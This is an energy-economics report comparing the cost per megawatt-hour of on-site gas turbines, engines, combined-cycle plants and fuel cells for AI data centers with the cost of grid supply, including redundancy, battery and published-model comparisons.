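# The cost of on-site and off-grid power for AI data centers compared with grid supply

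## What is being compared: grid supply, on-site generation and cost per megawatt-hour

The largest data centers now being built for artificial intelligence draw a gigawatt or more, about as much as a big nuclear reactor produces. Data center owners have traditionally bought power from the local utility, but many developers in the United States now plan to generate their own at or beside the data center, mostly by burning natural gas. The main attraction of this on-site generation is that developers don't have to wait for a grid connection. Comparing its cost per megawatt-hour (MWh, the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour) with that of grid power is difficult, partly because the prices quoted for each often leave out different costs.

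Building a data center takes 12 to 24 months, while connecting it to the grid takes three to seven years, according to Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026). The longest waits are in the most crowded areas. Dominion Energy, Virginia's main utility, said in 2024 that connecting a large customer, which usually takes three to four years, could take up to seven (Axios, 2024). Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* (2024) reports that the longer wait applied only to data centers above 100 MW. The property firm JLL put the national average at four years, according to Bruns in the trade magazine *Site Selection*. Rabobank also cites a five-year average, but for power plants waiting to join the grid, not for customers.

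Much of the wait is construction. Before a large load can take power, the utility studies how the new demand would affect its network, approves the request and builds whatever is missing, a process called interconnection. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026) reports that the timetable of one utility, American Transmission Company, allows 6 to 18 months for planning and study, then 18 to 60 months for construction if the site needs a line extension. A utility may also promise 500 MW for 2027 and later delay it to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers are not available sooner, according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on this industry.

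Most of the evidence is American, but the mismatch between data center and grid construction times is worldwide. In *Electricity 2026* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) gives global figures of one to three years for a data center and 5 to 15 years for new grid infrastructure, though the second figure covers whole new lines, not just one customer's connection. The IEA's location-by-location analysis in *Energy and AI* (2025) found that grid constraints could delay about 20 percent of the data center capacity planned for construction by 2030.

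The cost of self-supply also matters for AI governance. If governments agree to limit the training of powerful AI systems, someone may attempt a covert training run, a large one hidden from the authorities or treaty partners who should know about it. Monitors might watch electricity use as one sign of such a run, but the utility has no record of consumption at a site that generates its own power. Kahrl and Frick note that grid operators have historically had limited ability to monitor generators on the customer's side of the meter.

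### Four ways to connect a data center

A data center that draws 1,000 MW at full load can be grid-supplied, grid-parallel, export-only or off-grid, under the classification in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

| Connection | Generation on site | Import limit | What happens at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | Backup only | 1,000 MW | The grid carries everything |
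| Grid-parallel, small plant | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | The plant carries 250 MW, the grid 750 MW |
| Grid-parallel, large plant, full import | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | The plant can carry everything, and so can the grid |
| Grid-parallel, large plant, limited import | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | The plant must carry at least 750 MW |
| Export-only | 1,200 MW | None | The plant carries everything and may sell the surplus |
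| Off-grid | 1,300 to 1,700 MW | None | The plant carries everything and covers its own failures |

The grid-parallel rows use numbers from Holbrook and colleagues, and the export-only row is an illustration on the same scale. The off-grid row applies the finding in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that reliable on-site gas power for a data center takes 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the load. Import rights let a site draw power from the grid when its own generation fails. If the whole plant fails in the limited-import case, the site has to find 750 MW elsewhere or switch off that much computing.

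"Behind the meter" and "off-grid" mean different things, although people in the industry use them interchangeably. The meter sits where the project's wires meet the grid's, and everything on the customer's side of it is behind the meter. The term describes only where the plant is, and many such sites also have a grid connection. Even an export-only site, which never buys power from the grid, stays electrically connected through its power plant, so its frequency moves with the grid's and the spinning mass of distant generators helps to steady it. An off-grid plant has to keep its frequency steady on its own.

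In the territory of PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, a behind-the-meter site can end up paying for a share of the grid as well as for its own plant. PJM long let electricity suppliers subtract their customers' behind-the-meter output from the peak demand that sets their transmission charges. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found those rules no longer reasonable, because PJM had to serve these customers but did not plan for their full load. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) recounts that finding and sets terms for new transmission services for co-located loads, which connect on the generator's side of its grid interconnection. Someone must take transmission service on such a load's behalf. The alternative, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) explains, is to disconnect the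 plant from PJM and run fully islanded.

Sources also use "behind the meter" loosely, which makes the published counts less clear. Rabobank lists the gas plants for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana as behind the meter, but Holbrook and colleagues say the utility, Entergy, supplies the campus over the grid.

A site's type can change over time. Many developers plan to use their generators as bridge power, running them until the grid connection arrives and then keeping them in reserve, as xAI did at Colossus 1 in Memphis. Others plan to keep on-site generation as the main supply and add a grid connection later as backup. "Islanded" describes a state of operation, so a grid-connected site is islanded while its grid breaker is open.

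### The generators

Gas accounts for more than 80 percent of the on-site capacity that American developers have announced, according to Rabobank. Some of it will come from aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to drive generators, typically at 25 to 50 MW each. Heavy-duty turbines produce around 400 MW each. A combined-cycle plant adds a steam turbine that runs on the gas turbine's exhaust heat, so it gets more electricity from the same fuel. Reciprocating engines are piston engines of roughly 0.5 to 20 MW, so a big campus may need hundreds of the smaller ones. Solid oxide fuel cells make electricity from natural gas electrochemically, without burning it, and Bloom Energy receives nearly all the orders for them.

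### What each price contains

A delivered grid price covers everything up to the data center's meter. The energy part rises with each megawatt-hour used and pays for fuel and wholesale power. The capacity part pays for having enough power stations ready at the hour of highest demand. The transmission and distribution part pays for the wires, though a gigawatt site normally connects at high voltage and makes little use of the local distribution network. Capacity and wires are mostly fixed costs because the utility has to build for the peak, and the equipment sits partly idle for the rest of the year.

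Utilities recover much of this fixed cost through a demand charge, which depends on the customer's highest draw in the billing period. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the data center developer CloudHQ, explains how a utility's approved costs become a customer charge, a demand charge, an energy charge and riders (add-ons for items such as fuel or state policy programs). A demand charge therefore bills for capacity and wires, so adding it to those costs counts the same money twice.

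Converting a demand charge into a price per megawatt-hour requires the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. Bertolacini and colleagues give 80 to 90 percent for data centers and 30 to 40 percent for homes. A charge of $10 per kilowatt per month then comes to about $16 per MWh at a load factor of 85 percent, and about $39 at 35 percent. Grid power therefore costs less per unit for customers with steady consumption, and data centers are among the steadiest.

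Connecting to the grid adds the cost of the substation, the line extension and sometimes upgrades deeper in the network. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that developers now often also have to post letters of credit or deposits, or sign take-or-pay commitments that fund new power plants.

A traditional tariff averages the cost of new equipment with that of plants and lines the utility bought decades ago, while an on-site plant is bought at today's prices. Some of the cost difference therefore comes from the age of the assets. That difference should shrink where regulators make large customers pay for the new capacity they require, which Bertolacini and colleagues note can cost more than the existing system's average.

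The price of on-site power includes the capital cost of the generators and of the transformers, switchgear and controls needed to run them as a power plant. It also includes gas and its delivery. A plant that must run without interruption generally needs firm gas transport, which is pipeline capacity that the owner reserves by contract and pays for whether or not any gas flows. The remaining costs are maintenance, spare units to cover breakdowns and servicing, and usually batteries, because AI computing can change its power demand faster than an engine or turbine can easily follow.

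Both grid supply and on-site generation include the cost of backup. Holbrook and colleagues put the average availability of the American grid at about 99.93 percent, or roughly six hours without power a year, and grid-supplied data centers generally buy standby generators to cover those hours. An on-site plant needs enough spare units to reach the same reliability; otherwise, its price is for a less reliable supply. Rabobank points out one advantage of on-site generation, which is that engines first used as bridge power can later replace the diesel generators the site would have needed anyway.

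### Levelized cost

The standard way to put a power plant's costs into one figure is the levelized cost of electricity (LCOE), which is discounted lifetime cost divided by discounted lifetime output:

LCOE = ( Σ (Iₜ + Mₜ + Fₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ ) / ( Σ Eₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ )

Here t is the year, Iₜ is investment in that year, Mₜ is operation and maintenance, Fₜ is fuel, and Eₜ is the electricity produced, in megawatt-hours. The sign Σ means a sum over all the years of the plant's life. The discount rate r is the annual return that investors require, and dividing by (1 + r)ᵗ gives later dollars and megawatt-hours less weight than present ones.

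If the owner pays for the plant at the start, and output and running costs stay the same every year, the expression reduces to something one can work out on paper:

LCOE = (K × CRF + O) / (8,760 × CF) + H × G + V

K is the capital cost per megawatt of installed capacity. O is the fixed yearly cost per megawatt, including any firm gas transport. The number 8,760 is the hours in a year, CF is the capacity factor, H is the heat rate, G is the price of gas per million British thermal units (Btu), and V is the maintenance cost that rises with each megawatt-hour. CRF is the capital recovery factor, the share of the original outlay that the plant must earn each year to repay it with interest over n years:

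CRF = r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

The yearly charge for capital is calculated like a mortgage payment. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it is 11.7 percent of the upfront cost over 20 years, 16.3 percent over ten and 26.4 percent over five. The lifetime matters more than the discount rate here, since cutting the rate to 7 percent only lowers the ten-year figure to 14.2 percent. Bridge power looks so expensive on paper because an owner who writes off the generators over five years needs more than twice the yearly payment of one who runs them for 20, unless the machines can be resold or kept as backup.

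Heat rate is the fuel energy a plant burns per unit of electricity, so lower is better. A plant that burns 8 million Btu per MWh turns about 43 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. With gas at $4 per million Btu, the plant's fuel costs $32 per MWh.

Capacity factor is a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Overbuild is the capacity the owner installs beyond the load, which lowers the capacity factor. If the plant exports no power, its capacity factor equals the load factor divided by one plus the overbuild, so a load factor of 85 percent and an overbuild of 50 percent give about 57 percent. At that load factor, every $1,000 per kilowatt of capital cost, repaid over ten years at 10 percent, adds about $22 per MWh with no overbuild and about $33 per MWh with 50 percent overbuild.

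Published estimates do not always make clear which capacity factor they use. Rabobank's inputs include an overbuild of 40 to 65 percent and a capacity factor of 75 to 90 percent. A fleet 40 percent larger than its load cannot average more than about 71 percent of its capacity unless it sells power elsewhere, so Rabobank's capacity factor presumably describes the load, or only the units that are running. Applying it to the whole fleet would understate the capital cost per megawatt-hour.

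The power premium is the cost of on-site power minus the delivered price of grid power for the same load. A 1,000 MW data center with a load factor of 85 percent uses about 7.4 million MWh a year, so each $10 per MWh of premium costs its owner about $74 million annually. Most developers who build on-site power are paying to get electricity sooner, in 2027 rather than 2031 for example, and levelized cost does not account for that difference in timing.

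## Working out the cost of power from turbines, engines and fuel cells

The levelized cost formula needs a capital cost, a heat rate, a maintenance cost and a working life for each kind of generator. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) gives recent installed prices for most of the machines that data center developers are buying. Heat rates and maintenance costs change more slowly. The US Energy Information Administration's *Cost and Performance Characteristics of New Generating Technologies, Annual Energy Outlook 2023* (2023) lists both for typical new plants, with costs in 2022 dollars.

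Manufacturers usually quote efficiency without counting the heat that leaves with the water vapor in the exhaust. EIA heat rates count all the heat in the gas, so efficiencies calculated from them are several percentage points lower than manufacturers' figures. The EIA rates are the right ones for working out a fuel bill, because American gas suppliers also bill for all the heat.

### How the five options work

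A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through blades that turn a shaft. An aeroderivative turbine uses a jet engine as its core. Two GE Vernova models dominate this market, one of about 34 MW and one of about 57 MW, and Pandey and colleagues put the installed cost at $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt. These turbines go from cold to full output in five to ten minutes. EIA gives a heat rate of 9.1 million Btu per MWh, or about 37 percent efficiency.

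Turbines burn more gas per megawatt-hour when they run below full output. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models this by multiplying an aeroderivative turbine's rated efficiency by 1 − 0.10 × (1 − β), where β is output as a share of capacity. At 60 percent output, the turbine loses 4 percent of its rated efficiency, and the largest class of turbine loses 8 percent. The actual loss at low output is probably larger than modeled, since Pandey and colleagues report that efficiency drops substantially below half load. Operators can avoid most of the loss by switching some turbines off and running the rest near full output.

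Overhauling an aeroderivative turbine can mean replacing its whole core, and some vendors install a spare to reduce downtime. RaboResearch's *The marathon* (2026) assumes that aeroderivatives and piston engines in continuous use need a major rebuild about once a decade.

Industrial turbines work the same way but are designed for use on the ground. They run cooler and have simpler parts, so they cost less to buy and service. Units of 5 to 50 MW cost $1,500 to $1,800 per kilowatt. But they are less efficient and take about 20 minutes to reach full output. xAI's first turbines in Memphis were rented 16 MW industrial turbines. The closest EIA entry is a 237 MW turbine with a heat rate of 9.9, which is only a rough stand-in for the smaller machines.

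Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, as a car engine does. High-speed models produce roughly 3 to 5 MW each and medium-speed models 7 to 20 MW, and Pandey and colleagues put the installed cost of both at $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt. EIA lists a heat rate of 8.3 million Btu per megawatt-hour, or 41 percent efficiency. Engines have a larger efficiency advantage over turbines at 50 to 80 percent of full output, where a plant with many spare units often runs them. They also lose less power than turbines in hot weather.

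The drawback is upkeep. If each engine needs minor servicing every 2,000 hours, a plant with 500 of them needs about 40 services a week. An engine can run for 40,000 to 80,000 hours (about 4.5 to 9 years of continuous running) before its first major overhaul, according to Latitude Media's *Is the gas turbine bottleneck solving itself*.

*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) gives turbines an efficiency of 45 to 50 percent and engines 35 to 40 percent, citing industry experience. The EIA ranks them the other way round, and the calculations here use its figures because they come from an engineering firm's cost and performance study. If aeroderivative turbines reached 47 percent, their fuel would cost about $7 per MWh less than at the EIA's efficiency, with gas at $4 per million Btu.

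For combined-cycle plants, Newkirk and colleagues assume that a boiler captures 80 percent of the gas turbine's exhaust heat and that a steam turbine converts 34 percent of that heat into electricity. A gas turbine with 40 percent efficiency gives off 1.5 units of heat for every unit of electricity it makes, so the steam turbine adds 1.5 × 0.80 × 0.34, or about 0.41 units of electricity. This raises overall efficiency to 56 percent with no extra fuel. The EIA heat rate for a 418 MW combined-cycle plant is 6.4 million Btu per MWh, about 30 percent below that of an aeroderivative turbine.

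These plants also used to be cheap. EIA put their cost at $1,176 to $1,330 per kilowatt in 2022 dollars, while Rabobank now puts it at $2,300 to $2,500. They take half an hour or more to start and are best suited to running steadily for decades.

In a solid oxide fuel cell, oxygen from the air picks up electrons and crosses a ceramic layer as ions, which combine with hydrogen stripped from the natural gas. That reaction pushes electrons around a circuit. Bloom Energy combines stacks of about 1 kW each into 325 kW generating units. Pandey and colleagues give a heat rate of 6 to 7, as good as a combined-cycle plant's, and a capital cost of $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt. Bloom doesn't advertise how fast its units ramp up, and Pandey and colleagues take this as a sign that the units are too slow for emergency backup.

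Fuel cell stacks wear out after five or six years, and replacing them makes up about 65 percent of service costs. Bloom does not disclose the dollar figures. EIA lists fuel cell maintenance at about $35 per kilowatt per year plus $0.66 per MWh, which looks low given how often the stacks need replacing.

### One engine plant, worked through

In this example, an engine plant costs $1,850 per kilowatt and is overbuilt by 40 percent. The owner recovers the capital over ten years at 10 percent, and the data center's average demand is 85 percent of its peak.

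Each kilowatt of peak load needs 1.4 kW of engines, which cost $2,590. The capital recovery factor for ten years at 10 percent is 0.163, so the yearly charge is about $421. Over a year, that kilowatt of load uses 8,760 × 0.85 = 7,446 kWh, or 7.446 MWh. Dividing the yearly charge by that energy gives a capital cost of about $57 per MWh.

Fuel adds $34 per MWh, assuming gas at $4 per million Btu and a heat rate of 8.5 million Btu per MWh. This heat rate is slightly worse than the EIA figure, to allow for some running below full output. The gas price excludes pipeline charges.

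EIA lists engine maintenance at $6.40 per MWh plus $39.57 per kilowatt per year. The yearly part applies to all 1.4 kW, including spares, and adds $7.44 per MWh. Maintenance therefore comes to about $14 per MWh, which brings the total to about $104 per MWh.

| Engine plant | Capital | Fuel | Maintenance | Total, $/MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 57 | 34 | 14 | 104 |
| Capital recovered over 20 years | 41 | 34 | 14 | 89 |
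| The same, with a half-price rebuild in year ten | 49 | 34 | 14 | 97 |
| Capital recovered over 5 years | 92 | 34 | 14 | 140 |
| 65% overbuild | 67 | 34 | 15 | 116 |
| Gas at $8 | 57 | 68 | 14 | 138 |
| 65% overbuild and gas at $8 | 67 | 68 | 15 | 150 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Spreading the capital over 20 years saves $15 before counting a rebuild, which the engines would need about halfway through. If the rebuild costs half the original outlay, it reduces that saving by about $8. The base case may also understate maintenance costs. RaboResearch counts overhauls and rebuilds separately from ordinary operating costs, and the $14 used here may not cover all the overhauls needed during ten years of heavy use.

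Doubling the gas price adds more to the cost of power than any other single change in the table except a five-year recovery period, which adds slightly more. Each extra dollar per million Btu adds $8.50 per MWh for the engine plant. It adds about $11.60 for the turbine plants without steam recovery that Newkirk and colleagues model, partly because those turbines burn more gas and partly because Newkirk and colleagues also count the plant's own power use and the losses between the generator and the chips. Some of those losses also occur in a grid-supplied data center.

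The 85 percent load factor is slightly generous. In the same study, a computer with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws 7.3 kW on average during training and 8.5 kW at most, a ratio of 86 percent. Designers size the power plant for that maximum and for cooling on the hottest days, plus a 5 percent margin, so average demand is at most 82 percent of the plant's required capacity. At an 80 percent load factor, the base case costs about $4 more.

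### All five on the same assumptions

The next table repeats the base-case calculation for every option, using the middle of each capital cost range. It uses the aeroderivatives' maintenance costs for industrial turbines, because EIA's figures for a 237 MW machine would understate the upkeep of small ones. For fuel cells, it uses EIA's maintenance figures and adds nothing for replacement stacks.

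| Option | Capital cost, $/kW | Heat rate | Capital | Fuel | Maintenance | Total, $/MWh | Total over 20 years | Total with gas at $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbines | 1,850 | 9.1 | 57 | 36 | 9 | 102 | 86 | 138 |
| Industrial turbines | 1,650 | 9.9 | 50 | 40 | 9 | 99 | 85 | 138 |
| Reciprocating engines | 1,850 | 8.5 | 57 | 34 | 14 | 104 | 89 | 138 |
| Combined-cycle plant | 2,400 | 6.4 | 73 | 26 | 6 | 105 | 85 | 131 |
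| Solid oxide fuel cells | 3,500 | 6.5 | 107 | 26 | 7 | 140 | 110 | 166 |

Four of the five options are within $6 per MWh of each other. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the capital costs alone, so a developer who needs power quickly can choose whichever of the four is available with little effect on cost. Engines save money on fuel, but higher maintenance costs offset the savings. At today's gas price, a combined-cycle plant's efficiency saves about $11 per MWh compared with an aeroderivative turbine, but its higher purchase price adds about $17. At the old EIA capital cost of $1,330, power from a combined-cycle plant would have cost about $72 per MWh, so the rise in turbine prices has eliminated a large advantage.

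Some of that advantage returns with long use or when gas is expensive. The 20-year column makes aeroderivatives and engines look cheaper than they are because it leaves out their rebuilds, while a combined-cycle plant can run for 20 years with less extra spending.

Fuel cells have the highest total in all three cases, and replacing the stacks would raise it further. Each $500 per kilowatt the owner spends on new stacks in year five adds about $9 per MWh to the ten-year figure. But a plant made of hundreds of small units needs far less than 40 percent overbuild, which would lower the total.

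### How many spare units a site needs

The number of spares an off-grid site needs depends more on how many units it has than on their type.

Suppose each generator, whatever its size, is available 95 percent of the time, an illustrative round number that allows for both faults and servicing. Suppose also that breakdowns are independent. A site that needs two units and has three is short of power whenever at least two are out, which happens 0.7 percent of the time, or about 64 hours a year. A fourth unit cuts this to about four hours a year, but the site has then paid for twice the capacity it uses.

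In general, if the site needs m units and installs N, the chance of a shortfall is

P = Σ C(N, k) × aᵏ × (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to m − 1

Here a is the availability of one unit, k is the number of units working, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of N. The table gives the smallest fleet that can supply a site's full load at least 99.93 percent of the time, the average availability of the American grid.

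| Units needed | Unit size at a 200 MW site | Unit size at a 1,000 MW site | Units installed | Overbuild | Hours short per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 MW | 500 MW | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| 4 | 50 MW | 250 MW | 7 | 75% | 2 |
| 8 | 25 MW | 125 MW | 12 | 50% | 2 |
| 20 | 10 MW | 50 MW | 26 | 30% | 2 |
| 40 | 5 MW | 25 MW | 48 | 20% | 5 |

Smaller units need less overbuild because a plant has more of them, so their failures average out. In a fleet of 48, two or three units are usually out, and very rarely more than eight. In a fleet of four, usually none are out, but one failure removes a quarter of the capacity, and the owner has to be ready for two units to be out at once. As the fleet grows, the overbuild it needs falls toward about 5 percent, just enough to replace the average number of units out of service. Small sites have fewer units of a given size, so they need proportionally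 more overbuild. With 25 MW turbines, a 200 MW campus needs 50 percent overbuild, compared with 20 percent for a 1,000 MW campus.

The result depends heavily on each unit's reliability. If each unit is available 97 percent of the time, 11 installed units could be enough for the site that needs eight, an overbuild of 38 percent.

The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that generators fail independently. A break in the gas pipeline stops every engine on the site, including any spares that use the same pipeline, and a heat wave cuts the output of all the turbines just as cooling demand peaks. Newkirk and colleagues use a similar binomial formula for breakdowns, but they also give their gas plant a full set of diesel generators with at least 72 hours of fuel. Servicing is less of a problem because operators can schedule it for cooler months, when the site needs less power.

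Actual designs have overbuild in this range. For a 200 MW load, Pandey and colleagues describe a fleet of 26 engines of 11 MW each (43 percent overbuild) and a fleet of nine 30 MW aeroderivative turbines (35 percent). In the turbine fleet, seven run at about 95 percent output, one is ready to start and one covers for maintenance. At 95 percent availability, the nine turbines would fall short of full load for about 73 hours a year, so they would need better reliability or other backup to match the grid. In a hot climate, the same load may need 10 or 11 turbines.

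Some of the overbuild that people quote is capacity for cooling. At a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, 2.3 GW of engines will supply 1.4 GW of computing equipment, so generating capacity exceeds the computing load by 64 percent. The campus needs 1.4 to 1.5 times its computing load, mostly because of cooling in hot weather, and redundancy adds only 10 to 17 percent to that. A grid-supplied site would also need power for cooling. Enverus, an energy data company, forecasts 31.6 GW of on-site generation to serve 25.5 GW of new industrial demand by 2030, an average overbuild of 24 percent.

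Rabobank's overbuild range of 40 to 65 percent may be relative to computing load. If so, the true overbuild is much smaller and the estimated cost of power from the engine plant is too high. At 15 percent overbuild, the cost is about $93 per MWh instead of $104. Each additional ten percentage points of overbuild adds about $4.60 per MWh.

Options that looked alike in the earlier comparison also differ in cost once each technology has its own overbuild. At a 1,000 MW site, 20 MW engines and 25 MW aeroderivative turbines need about 20 percent, which gives roughly $95 per MWh for the engines and $93 for the turbines. Fuel cells need perhaps 10 percent, for about $116 before any extra stack costs. A combined-cycle plant made of 500 MW blocks needs 100 percent, and its power costs about $138. Developers who want its fuel savings would do better to back it up with small turbines, engines or a grid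 connection than with more large blocks.

Shrinking the units helps only to a limited extent, because bigger plants cost less per kilowatt. Newkirk and colleagues scale turbine plant costs with capacity to the power of 0.67, so doubling a plant's size cuts its capital cost per kilowatt by about 20 percent.

Many AI sites may not need to match the grid's reliability. Large training clusters already stop fairly often because of hardware faults, and Pandey and colleagues report that developers using bridge power for training can avoid overbuilding for redundancy. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that plan for 99 or 99.9 percent uptime while off-grid and expect a later grid connection to raise it. For a 200 MW site with 10 MW engines, accepting 99 percent uptime cuts the fleet from 26 engines to 24 and saves about $5 per MWh, but adds up to 50 hours a year without full power.

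### Batteries for load swings

The power demand of AI training can also change in a fraction of a second, a problem that spare generators don't solve. Thousands of chips compute in step, so their power use falls together when they pause to exchange results or save their progress, and jumps back when they resume. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes these changes as rapid and correlated, so the swings of individual chips add up across the site instead of canceling out.

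A generator can't adjust its fuel supply as quickly as the load can change. If the load suddenly drops, the turbine briefly produces more power than the site uses, and the surplus speeds up the shaft. Because the shaft's speed sets the frequency of the electricity, the frequency rises above its normal level, which is 60 Hz in the United States. When the load returns, the shaft slows and the frequency falls. Large frequency deviations can trip breakers and damage equipment. A 100 MW swing might be a third of an off-grid plant's output, but on a large grid it is a tiny share of the total, and thousands of spinning machines absorb it.

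Ghosh and colleagues simulated a 300 MW off-grid training site whose load swings between about 200 and 300 MW. They scaled up the power profile of a single Nvidia machine training a small language model, which assumes that power use rises and falls at the same time across the whole site.

Eight turbines of 40 MVA each (a measure close to megawatts) could just cover the peak, but the frequency reached 61.5 Hz. Ten turbines did better, but the simulation still had large swings, and the repeated twisting forces would shorten the turbines' lives. Adding a battery that followed the turbines' frequency made little difference. Four turbines worked when paired with a 200 MVA battery and solar system that set the frequency itself. The battery handled the fast changes while the turbines adjusted slowly.

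The four turbines in that design can't supply even the 200 MW minimum, so the solar panels and battery have to provide energy as well as smoothing. A site without solar panels would need the full set of gas generators and the battery.

Operators have other ways to handle the swings. Flywheels can supply or absorb power for 5 to 30 seconds. Synchronous condensers, which are generators spinning without an engine, add inertia. Software can keep the chips' power use above a minimum level, though this wastes some electricity. xAI uses Tesla batteries, VoltaGrid pairs its engines with synchronous condensers, and Bloom claims that its fuel cells need no extra equipment. A battery can also carry part of the load for the few minutes that a spare turbine takes to start.

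We assume a battery that can supply a third of the site's peak load, about the size of the simulated swing. At the EIA price of $1,270 per kilowatt, and with the same ten-year recovery, it adds about $9 per MWh in capital costs and $2 in maintenance. S&P Global (2026) gives a price of $2,103 per kilowatt for a ten-hour battery, or about $210 per kilowatt-hour of storage. At that rate, two hours of storage would add only about $3 per MWh, but this is probably too low because a short-duration battery still needs full-sized power electronics. A battery as large relative to the load as the one in the simulation would cost twice as much, adding $6 to $23 per MWh.

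Some of this cost can also apply to grid-connected sites, because some utilities limit how fast a large customer's demand may change. Southern Company, for example, allows 20 MW per minute, averaged over ten minutes, according to Ghosh and colleagues. A training site on its network would also need some smoothing.

With batteries, power from the engine plant in the worked case costs roughly $107 to $115 per MWh. This estimate may still be too low. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a typical off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. If cooling and other needs raise the peak load to 1.4 to 1.5 times the computing load, as in Texas, that equals $3,300 to $3,600 per kilowatt of peak load, compared with about $2,700 to $3,000 for the engines and battery in the worked case. With the same fuel and maintenance costs, power from such a plant would cost about $121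 to $126 per MWh.

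## What published cost models find

The calculations so far put power from gas engines at a large site at about $95 to $115 per MWh. Published models give figures from $47 to $300 per MWh. EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) warns that comparing levelized costs directly across technologies is a misleading test of competitiveness. Comparing results from different models is just as risky, because their cost estimates for the same machine can differ widely if they assume different lifetimes, interest rates or running hours.

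### RaboResearch's two estimates

Rabobank's research arm, RaboResearch, published two comparisons seven weeks apart. In May 2026, it estimated that on-site gas power costs $100 to $165 per MWh and grid power $90 to $95, a premium of $5 to $75 for on-site power. Its inputs included engines at $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt, gas at $4.00 to $4.50 per million Btu and repayment over ten years, plus the overbuild and capacity factors discussed earlier.

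Those inputs alone don't produce the top of the range, $165 per MWh. With a 10 percent discount rate and the EIA's maintenance costs, the most favorable values give about $89 and the least favorable about $139. Reaching $165 requires a repayment period of between six and seven years. Rabobank may have used such a period, since it lists the length of the bridge period among the factors that affect its estimate.

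Rabobank's inputs also include a 2025 cost range from the investment bank Lazard for peaking plants, which run only when demand is high. The current edition of Lazard's annual cost survey, *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), gives a range of $144 to $276 per MWh for gas peakers, assuming they run for only 10 to 15 percent of the year. The same machines running for 85 percent of the year would cost about $57 to $71 per MWh, before any spare units or extra overhauls. A peaker's levelized cost is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a plant that runs all the time, and it may have made Rabobank's upper figure too high.

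In June, RaboResearch used a different measure, which it calls the sustained cost of delivered energy. It adds up everything the owner has spent by a given year and divides by all the electricity delivered by then:

Sustained cost after n years = (K + Σ (Mₜ + Fₜ + Rₜ)) / Σ Eₜ, summed over years 1 to n

Rₜ is the cost of overhauls and rebuilds, and the other symbols have the same meanings as in the levelized cost formulas. Gas starts at $3.50 per million Btu, and running costs rise with inflation at 2.5 percent a year.

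Over five years, power costs $107 per MWh from engines, $106 from aeroderivative turbines and $101 from combined-cycle plants. RaboResearch compares these with $86 for grid power, the average price American industrial customers paid in 2025. On these figures, a developer who needs power for five years pays $15 to $21 per MWh more than the grid price, depending on the machine.

After that, the combined-cycle plant's cost falls to about $55 by year 15 and toward $50 by year 30. The cost of engines and aeroderivatives falls into the $80s by year nine, then jumps back to about $100 in year ten, when the owner has to rebuild the fleet. It then falls again until the next rebuild raises it around year 20.

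A jump of about $20 per MWh over ten years of output implies a rebuild cost of around $1,300 per kilowatt, or about 70 percent of the price of a new engine plant. The earlier worked example used 50 percent. Using 70 percent instead would raise the 20-year cost of engine power in that example from $97 to about $100 per MWh.

The peaks matter less than they seem to. The year-ten figure spreads the full cost of the rebuild over the electricity already produced, so it applies to an owner who rebuilds the engines and then immediately shuts them down. An owner who expects a grid connection in year ten would shut the engines down just before the rebuild and pay the year-nine cost.

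### Adding interest to the 15-year figure

RaboResearch's description of its method covers inflation, fuel, maintenance and rebuilds but mentions no discount rate, and its combined-cycle results appear to include no cost of capital. With no interest, the formula reproduces the published figures of $101 per MWh after five years, $55 after 15 and $50 after 30. This assumes that the plant costs $2,450 per kilowatt, which is within Rabobank's range, runs at a capacity factor of 75 percent, burns 6.4 million Btu per MWh and has other running costs of $3 per MWh.

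At a capacity factor of 75 percent, each kilowatt produces 6.57 MWh a year. $2,450 spread evenly over 15 years is $163 a year, or $25 per MWh. Fuel and other running costs average $30 per MWh including inflation, for a total of $55 per MWh.

If investors require a 10 percent return, the yearly capital charge becomes $2,450 × 0.1315, or $322, which is $49 per MWh. Running costs fall from $30 to $29 per MWh because the higher discount rate gives less weight to later years, when inflation has raised them most. The total is about $78 per MWh, compared with $70 at a 7 percent return.

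| Combined-cycle plant over 15 years | Capital | Fuel and other running costs | Total, $/MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interest | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| 7% cost of capital | 41 | 29 | 70 |
| 10% cost of capital | 49 | 29 | 78 |

Interest also narrows the cost gap between technologies. On the same assumptions, an engine plant rebuilt in year ten costs about $82 per MWh over 15 years without interest and $95 with it. The combined-cycle plant's cost advantage shrinks from $27 to $17 per MWh because capital makes up more of its cost. Over five years, interest raises the cost of both to about $125, roughly $40 above an $86 grid price, compared with a premium of $15 to $21 based on RaboResearch's figures.

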